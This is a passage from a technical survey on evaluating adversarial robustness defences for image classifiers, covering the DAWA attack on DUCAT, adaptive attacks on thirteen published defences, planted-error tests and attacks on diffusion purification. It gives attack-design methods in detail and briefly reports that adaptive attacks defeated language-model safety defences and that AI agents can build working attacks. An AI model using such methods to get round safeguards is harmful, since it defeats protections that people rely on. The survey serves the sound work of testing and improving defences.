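$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_y} = p_y - \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_{y+C}} = p_{y+C} - (1-\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_i} = p_i \ \text{ for the rest.}$$

The attack always raises the logits of the remaining classes. When the true class and its dummy have equal logits, α is ½ and each of their probabilities is below ½, so both derivatives are negative and the attack lowers both logits. With an abrupt switch, α would be 0 or 1, and the attack would lower one of the two while raising the other. The image could then move back and forth between two classes that give the same answer.

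This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found when they varied c from 0.1 to 100. On the network trained with PGD and DUCAT, the attack worked best when c was about 2 and was weaker at 100, where the switch is almost abrupt.

The basic version of DAWA runs for 100 iterations from a random start, with momentum and a step size that shrinks over time. A longer version uses 1,000 iterations and adds targeted runs, which raise the probability of a chosen wrong class and its dummy instead of lowering the probability of the true class and its dummy.

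### DUCAT under the new attack

At ε = 8/255, Yu and colleagues attacked DUCAT networks trained with three methods: plain PGD training; MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong; and Consistency-AT, which encourages similar predictions for differently altered copies of an image. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results without DUCAT. All figures are percentages.

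| Data set and training | Clean, without DUCAT | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 iterations | DAWA, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.92 | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93 | 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
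| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.56 | 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83 | 56.73 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 58.53 | 72.29 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

DAWA lowered accuracy in every case. On the first network in the table, three iterations of DAWA lowered accuracy more than about 4,900 iterations of AutoAttack.

The comparison with networks trained without DUCAT is more damaging to the defence than the fall from 58.61% to 29.52%. In all six cases, accuracy under the longer DAWA attack was well below the accuracy that the same training method without dummy classes kept under AutoAttack. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, DUCAT raised clean accuracy by six points and lowered robustness by at least 17 points, unless AutoAttack also badly overrates ordinary PGD-trained networks, which is unlikely. The networks that gained the most clean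 accuracy generally lost the most robustness, which is the trade-off DUCAT was supposed to avoid.

Wang and colleagues summarise each network by the mean of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT raised this mean from 64.8 to 73.7. When DAWA replaces AutoAttack, the mean with DUCAT is only 59.2, below the 64.8 measured under AutoAttack without the defence. Some robustness remains, since the network with DUCAT still has 29.52% accuracy under DAWA.

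Wang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Yu and colleagues did not attack the TRADES version, the WideResNets or Levi and Kontorovich's defence, so none of these has a DAWA figure.

### Two sets of figures and the word "certifies"

The fall to 29.52% in the abstract is for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and DUCAT and attacked for 1,000 iterations. A chart near the start of the DAWA paper shows different values for the same defence: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the 100-iteration DAWA and 26.42% under the 1,000-iteration version. These values match no network in either paper's tables, including the WideResNets, and may come from another training run. Both sets show a drop of about 30 points from AutoAttack to the longer DAWA, so the conclusion is the same whichever is right, but a reader can trace only the table's figures to a known network.

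Even in the table, the two attacks may not have run on the same weights, because the clean, PGD and AutoAttack columns repeat three-run averages published by Wang and colleagues, while the DAWA columns are new. Differences between training runs could explain a gap of a point or two, but hardly one of 29 points.

Yu and colleagues also write in their introduction that AutoAttack "certifies" 58.61% robustness, but only a proof could do that. If 58.61% were a proven lower bound, DAWA's 29.52% would be impossible. Both figures are upper bounds, so they are compatible, and the lower one is more informative.

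### Is DAWA fitted to its target?

DAWA is clearly built for dummy-class defences. An ordinary classifier has no dummy logit for the second half of DAWA's loss, and without that half the loss is just MIFPE. Yu and colleagues also studied c on the networks they were attacking, and may have tuned it to the test images.

None of this weakens the finding about DUCAT. A cat image classified as "dog" or as the dummy dog class is a real error, whatever loss the attack used. Here it is the defence that is fitted to an attack, because it relies on attacks that only push inputs out of class y. It relies on this both in training, where no attack is designed to push inputs out of the dummy class as well, and in testing.

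Yu and colleagues' claim that DAWA is a test for dummy-class defences in general needs more support, because all six networks they tested use DUCAT. They take consistent results across three training methods and two data sets as evidence that DAWA generalises. The obvious next test would be Levi and Kontorovich's defence, which has the same paired outputs and could be attacked in the same way.

It is also unclear how much of the failure belongs to AutoAttack itself. Yu and colleagues argue that its component attacks share a flawed objective. An evaluator could instead keep AutoAttack as it is and change what it receives, by replacing each pair of logits with the higher of the two:

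$$m_k = \max(z_k,\, z_{k+C}), \qquad k = 1,\dots,C .$$

These C merged logits give the same final answers as the original defence, and the usual margin computed on them is the correct success condition. In the example, perturbation A becomes 5, 2.5 and 0, which AutoAttack would count as a failed attack, and B becomes 3.5, 4 and 0, which it would count as a misclassification. Levi and Kontorovich already use this maximum to make predictions. The merged version might be weaker than DAWA, because at each step it uses only the higher logit in each pair, much as DAWA does with an abrupt switch. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report running it. The result would show how much of the 29-point gap needed a new loss, and how much came from giving AutoAttack outputs that were not the defence's final answer.

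## Thirteen defences, each re-attacked with a method made for it

DAWA is an attack designed around how DUCAT's dummy classes behave. Tramèr and colleagues had taken the same approach on a larger scale in 2020, when they designed an attack for each of thirteen published defences and got past all of them. Their results are the best evidence on whether it is fair to judge a defence by an attack made for it.

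*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the forerunner of this work, examined nine defences in 2018. Its attacks completely defeated six of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the seventh. The claims made for the other two, which both used adversarial training, held up. Only about a third of new defences then came with a test against an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all did, so Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the newer defences were robust.

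### How they chose and attacked the defences

Each defence had passed review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They report on every defence they first selected, so they did not drop any that held up. But they did not choose the thirteen at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for published defences in general.

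For each defence, the attackers first read the paper and code, looking for reasons the original attack might have missed errors. They then wrote the simplest loss that would lead to a real error, ran a known attack on it, and revised their hypothesis if the attack failed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the thirteen defences, shows what simplifying the loss can mean. It gives every class its own detector. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. To get a cat accepted as a dog, an attacker has to fool only the classifier and the dog detector. The original attack tried to raise the scores of wrong-class detectors in general, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead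 chose one wrong class at a time, perturbed the image until the classifier picked that class, and then raised only that class's detector score. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

The table gives results for six of the defences on CIFAR-10, as percentage accuracy under attack.

| Defence | What it does | Budget | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
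| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |
| Mixup inference | Averages the outputs for blends of the image with other images | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 50 | 32 |
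| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | Picks the class whose detector gives the highest score | 8/255 | 55 | 37 |

The last three defences kept a good deal of accuracy, but this probably came from the adversarial training they all include, not from their new ideas. The network behind mixup inference scored 42.5% without the mixing step, so mixing added 1.4 points at most. The network used in ME-Net keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, which is more than ME-Net kept, and the detectors also did worse than ordinary PGD training. The k-winners-take-all network in the table had adversarial training as well, but lost nearly all the benefit of it.

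*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had found the same thing in a defence that recodes pixel values as strings of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% when re-attacked, well below adversarial training without the recoding. The recoding probably prevents the training attack from finding the network's errors, so the network never learns to correct them, much as in single-step training after a collapse.

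### Error-correcting codes: nearly 40% at ε = 0.5

Verma and Swami's error-correcting defence runs several networks on the same image. Each is trained to answer a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the image belongs to the group {cat, ship, truck, frog, deer} rather than to the other five classes. The correct answers for a class form a string of zeros and ones, called its code word, and the defence picks the class whose code word is closest to the networks' answers. If the code words differ in enough places, one or two wrong answers don't change the predicted class, so an attacker should have to fool several networks at once.

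Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which can't be the true robust accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, which is right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, any classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and the attack must have missed errors on roughly 30% of the images or more.

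Verma and Swami had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results. Accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, and they took this as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. A falling curve supports that conclusion only if accuracy also reaches chance once the budget is large enough to turn any image grey.

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. Each network's raw score passed through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, then through a logarithm and a softmax, and the cross-entropy (CE) loss took another logarithm. This sequence of operations is numerically very unstable, so the gradient was of little use to an attack. The problem is closely related to the rounding that stops CE attacks on super-fitted networks.

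They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack's calculation and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted an attack as successful if it caused an error at any step, not only the last. That brought accuracy below 5%. Apart from removing the two functions, which was specific to this defence, these changes would be sensible against almost any classifier.

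### Ensemble diversity: 48.4% with ten small steps

The ensemble-diversity defence also uses several networks, but trains them all on the full task and rewards them for differing from each other in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. This is meant to keep a perturbation that fools one network from fooling the others. Its best version had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at ε = 0.01, a perturbation limit of about two and a half brightness levels.

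Nothing in this design should harm the gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attacks had stopped too soon. PGD had taken ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε, so a pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. If a random start puts the value on one side of its original level, it cannot reach the edge on the other side.

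They kept PGD and changed its settings one by one:

| Change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |

More steps did not reduce accuracy further. Another attack, used on the remaining images, starts from a badly distorted image that the networks already misclassify and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% when repeated.

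Standard PGD with better settings removed 41 of the 48 points, so an attack made for one defence need not be unusual. The defence was fitted to the original attack only in that its score depended on that attack's small steps.

### Is it fair to tailor the attack?

Someone whose defence has failed in this way may object that the attackers read the code, tried several losses and step sizes, and reported whatever worked best. In most of machine learning, choosing a method by its results on the test case counts as overfitting. An attack chosen like this may fail on the next defence, so its success seems to provide little evidence about anything but its target.

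The re-attacks test the defences' claims, so it doesn't matter that each method was made for a particular defence. A claim of robust accuracy covers every allowed perturbation, including those from attacks not yet invented. One verified counterexample is therefore enough to show that an image is not robust, however the attacker found it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an asymmetry in which the attacker has to find only one successful attack, while the defender must show that none exists.

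Overfitting is a more natural worry for the defence than for the attack. The defence's designers know the standard attacks and can keep adjusting the network until it withstands them, so those attacks serve as training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likens a final adaptive attack, made after the design is fixed, to an evaluation on test data. If the designers then repair the defence, the next test needs an attack that accounts for the repair.

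The objection is right that breaking one implementation does not refute every version of an idea. One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial images partly by counting how many attack steps it takes to change the network's answer. The attack inside this detector followed the gradient itself, whereas PGD normally uses only the gradient's sign. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% without a single detection, but they think the defence would probably have worked better with the usual form of PGD. They also found that the network underlying ME-Net had some robustness of its own. It had trained only on reconstructed images, not on adversarial ones, yet they could not push its accuracy below 10% even without the step that deletes and reconstructs pixels. They say that the techniques behind these defences may have merit. Anyone who claims this for a new version still has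 to test that version.

Second, these attacks may not work on other defences. Many of the original evaluations went wrong because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues ask readers not to copy their attacks as templates, and offer an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

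An attack tailored to one defence can still reveal something about others. One of their methods, which makes an image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, worked against more than one detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that adversarial examples made for particular defences also fooled several others without being changed.

### When a counterexample counts

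The argument for tailored attacks depends on the counterexamples being real. An evaluator has to check four things:

- The perturbation respects the budget for which the defence claimed robustness. A smaller one is also fair. A defence that mixes networks of different numerical precision reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1, and the new attack left 1.5% at ε = 0.031, which makes the result stronger.
- The true label has not changed. If the altered image really shows something else, a network that changes its answer may be right.
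- The complete defence makes the error. An attacker may search on an altered copy, such as one without the sigmoid, but the image counts only if it fools the original.
- The attack's code does not change the network or count the wrong thing as a success, such as the chance errors of a randomised defence. One of the thirteen misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

The second check is the easiest to forget, because evaluators normally assume that any change within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that changes within the usual kinds of budget can make people read an MNIST digit as a different one. It also describes a simple model that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Changes smaller than about 0.5 don't affect this model's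 output, so it counts as very robust, even though some of those changes make people see a different digit. One of the thirteen defences had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to change people's answer. A change of 8/255 to a colour photograph is much less likely to change its correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues used the defences' released code and, in most cases, their trained weights, and published their own attacks. They also offered the adversarial images to the groups that had built the defences. Twelve of the thirteen groups confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

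### Planting an error for the attack to find

Breaking a defence can show that its original evaluation was weak, but it takes a lot of work. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to test the attack used in an evaluation. They alter the defended network so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then check whether the attack finds one. If it doesn't, its failure against the original network is little evidence that the defence is robust.

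For each test image, the test works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more points on its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network up to its second-to-last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", and keep it only if it sorts all these points correctly. Otherwise skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the resulting network, starting from the clean image.

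The new network labels the clean image "inside" and the planted point "edge", so the planted point is an adversarial example. The attack succeeds on an image if it finds that point or any other point labelled "edge", and it passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits span the same range as the original ones, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small. Because of this rescaling, PGD with the CE loss would probably fail the test on a super-fitted network.

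They applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven, which confirms that those nine evaluations were too weak. The other two had not yet been broken.

Sarkar and colleagues had reported 60.15% accuracy for one of those two defences. Their attack found an error for only 4% of the altered networks. This low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to discover that the code mistakenly let the statistics in the normalisation layers keep changing during the attack, which changed the network too. With the statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

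The other was a detector of adversarial images. Detectors are given two tests. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first test and one that it rejects in the second, so an attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that took account of the detector scored 99%, and accuracy fell from a reported 99% to below 12%.

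Stronger attacks also seem to score higher on the test. On a third defence, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, the test scores of PGD and APGD dropped, while FAB's stayed at 100%.

A failed test does not show that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to finding a gap in a proof, where the theorem may still be true. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. The improved attacks that broke four of the defences also fell short of 95%, so even stronger attacks may exist.

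Two of the thirteen original evaluations passed the test despite being flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake, because the altered network always labels the clean image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, since random guessing found them for more than 75% of the images. An evaluator should therefore always run random guessing as a comparison, with about as many tries as the attack gets.

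The real errors may also be harder to find than the planted ones. Because the test replaces the last layer, it may remove the feature that misleads the attack. With an ordinary two-class layer, DUCAT would have no dummy classes left, and AutoAttack would probably pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual defences need their own version of the test. For DUCAT, that would mean giving each of the two new classes a dummy.

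### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, the best automated set at the time, had covered four of their thirteen defences, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defence completely. Fixed attack sets have had the same weakness in language-model safety testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that none of twelve defences withstood attacks adapted to them, although near-zero attack success rates had originally been reported for most of them.

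A language model that can read code and run experiments automates attacks differently, because it can generate hypotheses about a particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 more that teachers of the subject had rewritten as clean exercises. The model gets the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to return perturbed images. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of its value on clean images.

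In the first version of the study, from March 2025, most failures came before the choice of loss could matter. The agent that did best on the published code got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22. A single gradient step was useful on 13, and PGD succeeded on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library. The best agent never found the right fix for a defence with obfuscated gradients, a task that Tramèr and colleagues consider impossible to automate.

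The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that several agents together broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the exercises. A program can therefore already design some successful attacks without a human expert. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may break more.

However, success on the benchmark is a looser standard than a careful re-evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn that it does not definitively break a defence, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings. The halving rule also misses smaller overestimates. For example, an attack that lowered mixup inference's accuracy from about 57% to 43.9% would show that the defence adds almost nothing to its underlying network, but it might not count as a success.

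## Diffusion purification: attacks on a defence that changes at every run

Most of the defences discussed so far classify an image the same way every time, so a single wrong result is enough to show that an attack succeeded. Diffusion purification adds fresh random noise at every run, so an evaluator has to decide how many runs must give a wrong result for an attack to count as successful. In the re-evaluations of this defence, that decision changed the measured accuracy about as much as better attacks did.

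Purification cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, so it can protect a classifier that has had no adversarial training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the version that later studies have mostly attacked.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images. Image generators start it from pure noise, and it gradually produces a new picture. DiffPure starts it from a noisy copy of the input instead:

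1. It mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in small steps. At each step, it estimates which direction leads to a more natural image, moves slightly that way and adds a little new noise.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, the second stage takes 100 steps. With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, that is about 41 brightness levels, or five times the largest change the attacker may make.

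Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise grows. Too much noise would also erase the object, so they use a moderate amount. The proof doesn't establish how alike the images are at that noise level, or that denoising returns them to the right class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

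### Robust accuracy as an average over draws

Let ω stand for all the random numbers that DiffPure draws in one run. For a fixed ω, the purifier and classifier together are an ordinary deterministic function, $F_\omega$. The next run draws a new ω and so uses a different function, with class boundaries in slightly different places. If the defence runs once per image, its robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \Pr_\omega\big[F_\omega(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

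The attacker has to choose the perturbation before the defence draws its noise. If the attacker could see the noise first, they could choose a new perturbation for every draw, which is much easier. Suppose that, for a given image, every draw has some perturbation within the budget that causes an error, but no single perturbation causes an error in more than 10% of draws. The robust accuracy on that image is then at least 90%, but an attacker who knew the noise would succeed every time.

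Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on most draws. If $L_\omega(x)$ is the loss in one run, the attack follows the average gradient over $N$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega[L_\omega(x)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_x L_{\omega_k}(x).$$

With few runs, the signs that PGD takes from this gradient may be little better than guesses. Suppose one pixel's gradient has an average of 0.2 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 81%, and averaging 128 runs raises it to 99%.

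### Attacks fitted to one draw

An attacker can make the defence deterministic by fixing its random seed, then run PGD against that one function and count a success when it errs. The perturbation is fitted to one draw of the defence's randomness and may have no effect on the next. Accuracy measured on the draw used for the attack can therefore be lower than robust accuracy, so it is no longer an upper bound.

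Repeated testing has a similar effect even without a fixed seed. If the defence classifies an image correctly with probability $a$ in each run, the probability of at least one error in $k$ runs is $1-a^k$.

| Correct in a single run | At least one error in 10 runs | In 20 runs | In 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (unperturbed image) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 90% (perturbed image) | 0.65 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

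In this example, the attack lowered single-run accuracy by only eight points. An evaluator who counts any error in 20 runs as a successful attack would still report an 88% success rate, and would get 33% without any attack.

The evaluator should therefore save the perturbed image and run it again on random draws that the search never used. A hundred fresh runs would estimate a 10% error rate to within about three points, and would show whether the image had failed only once by chance.

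Sometimes, however, an attacker needs only one error. Someone trying to get a picture past a spam filter can keep resubmitting it, and succeeds even if the filter catches it nine times out of ten. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that many filters keep no record of earlier attempts, whereas a login system might block the attacker after about ten. For such attackers, the right measure is the probability of at least one error over as many runs as the system allows. The evaluator still needs this probability for unperturbed images, because an attacker can resubmit those too.

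The defender can reduce this risk by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. If a single run classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, a vote over ten runs will contain six or more wrong answers only about once in 7,000 votes. Voting over ten runs also takes ten times as much computation.

### The first re-evaluation changed only the search

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every calculation, and 100 passes through a diffusion model produce more than a graphics card can hold. Many earlier evaluations of purifiers used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier but computes the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. This works fairly well for mild filters such as JPEG compression. It is much less effective against diffusion purifiers because, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized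 Defenses*, they visibly alter even clean images.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image. It needs little memory, but numerical errors make the gradient inaccurate. They ran AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, and judged each attacked image by a single run of the defence. DiffPure scored 70.64% with WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier, over five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

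Lee and Kim (2023) tested these gradients in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. To compute the gradient, they replaced the 100 denoising steps with 20 larger ones, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. They used this surrogate only to find the perturbation, which they then tested on the full defence. The number of draws, the budget and the single-run rule stayed the same.

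| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with 200 steps | 74.38% | 46.84% |

The figure for AutoAttack with adjoint gradients is from Nie and colleagues, and the other three are from Lee and Kim. With PGD, changing only the gradients lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With AutoAttack, the same change altered accuracy by only seven points, so the choice of attack mattered too. Coarser surrogates made the attack less effective, with accuracy at 50.12% for a ten-step surrogate and 62.93% for a four-step one. The scoring rule did not contribute to this fall in accuracy.

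Lee and Kim's results also cast doubt on how much the randomness had helped. Nie and colleagues had tested a version of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86%, 31 points lower than with the noise, which they took as a sign that randomness makes the defence robust. When Lee and Kim attacked a similar version with ordinary backpropagation, its accuracy was 35.96%, only 11 points lower than the random version's. Much of the original gap probably came from the difficulty of attacking a random defence, though Lee and Kim's version also used fewer denoising steps.

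Another defence, GDMP, guides the denoising so that the purified image stays close to the input. Guidance made almost no difference to its accuracy under BPDA, but lowered it from 38.44% to 24.06% under surrogate gradients. This is likely because the guide is the attacked image itself, so the perturbation can also enter the purified image through the guidance.

On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lee and Kim lowered accuracy much less. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.93% in the original evaluation and 38.71% in theirs, which again used 20 draws and a single run. But their attack took only 20 PGD steps, and memory limited the surrogate to ten calls to the diffusion model, so this is weak evidence that the ImageNet version is more robust.

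### Exact gradients and stricter counting

Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient through all the denoising steps with checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recalculates everything else during the backward pass. The gradient is exact if the recalculated steps match the originals, but in earlier code they often did not. For example, one widely used software library rounded the step times slightly differently from the code that recalculated the steps. For guided purifiers, the gradient also left out the effect of the guide.

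They first kept the single-run rule. Ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). But Lee and Kim, using their surrogate, had already measured 46.84% and 51.13% on two classifiers. Under this rule, the exact gradients made the attack much quicker but didn't cause noticeably more errors.

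Accuracy was lowest when Kassis and colleagues changed the rule as well. They used 256 test images, so each accuracy has a standard error of two to three percentage points. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy in the main evaluations and the number of runs used to decide whether an image failed.

| Evaluation and classifier | Data set and budget | Draws per gradient | An image fails if | Accuracy |
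|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | a single run errs | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | a single run errs | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | any of 20 runs errs | 30.86% |
| Lee and Kim, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | a single run errs | 51.13% |
| Kassis and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | the majority of 10 runs errs | 39.45% |
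| Kassis and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | any of 10 runs errs | 17.19% |
| Nie and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 20 | a single run errs | 44.39% |
| Kassis and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 16 | the majority of 8 runs errs | 29.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 16 | any of 8 runs errs | 12.11% |

The majority-vote results are the strongest evidence against DiffPure. Accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 classifier was 12 points lower than in Lee and Kim's single-run test, even though voting normally helps the defender. *ADBM* (2024) had also improved on Lee and Kim's attack, lowering accuracy from 51.13% to 45.83%.

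### How much came from gradients and how much from scoring?

Kassis and colleagues also ran the crude BPDA attack on the larger CIFAR-10 classifier and scored it by both rules, so the two effects can be separated.

| Gradient | The majority of 10 runs errs | Any of 10 runs errs |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |

Accuracy falls by 55 points from the highest figure to the lowest. The gradients account for 33 of those points if they change before the scoring rule and 16 if they change after it, and the rule accounts for the rest. Averaged over the two orders, about 24 points come from the gradients and 31 from the rule. For GDMP, the gradients account for more than the rule, about 29 points compared with 18.

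The BPDA results show that the any-of-ten rule strongly favours the attacker. BPDA changed the majority answer for at most 28% of the images, but 67% counted as broken when one error was enough, so the defence must usually have been right on many of the images counted as broken.

The count favours the attack more than "any of ten" suggests, because the attack tests ten draws after every step, for up to 100 steps, and stops at the first success. An image can therefore go through up to 1,000 draws. If the defence got it wrong once in 500 runs throughout, the image would still count as broken with a probability of 0.86. Majority voting has the same problem to a lesser degree. An image classified correctly in 80% of runs would lose a given vote less than 1% of the time, but would lose at least one of 100 votes nearly half the time. Rerunning the defence on the saved images would show how many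 of the successes are repeatable.

A baseline for unperturbed images would help too. Kassis and colleagues print a clean accuracy of 89.06% beside the any-of-ten results, but it seems to come from single runs, since their corresponding ImageNet figure for one classifier, 73.63%, is identical to the single-run accuracy that Nie and colleagues had published. If it does, there is no record of how many clean images would be misclassified at least once in ten runs.

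With some purifiers, a faulty gradient hid far more errors. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. With these included, Kassis and colleagues measured an accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single misclassified run counted as a failure. The 25.78% figure is enough to refute the original result. The 2.73% figure is much less informative, because even a clean image classified correctly in 98% of runs would be misclassified at least once in 128 runs 92% of the time.

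### Compression as a purifier

Some purifiers have no randomness, so the scoring problem doesn't arise. In *Keep It Real* (August 2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues studied image compression. Compressing and decompressing an image discards fine detail and may also remove the perturbation. The learned codecs they tested always give the same output for the same input, so the attack doesn't need to average over draws.

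They found that codecs with high "realism" were the hardest to attack. A realistic codec fills in lost detail with plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree, while a less realistic one leaves blur or artefacts. One codec, CRDR, has a setting that controls realism. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under white-box PGD, with CRDR as the defence.

| PGD steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
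|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% | 46.14% | 62.02% |
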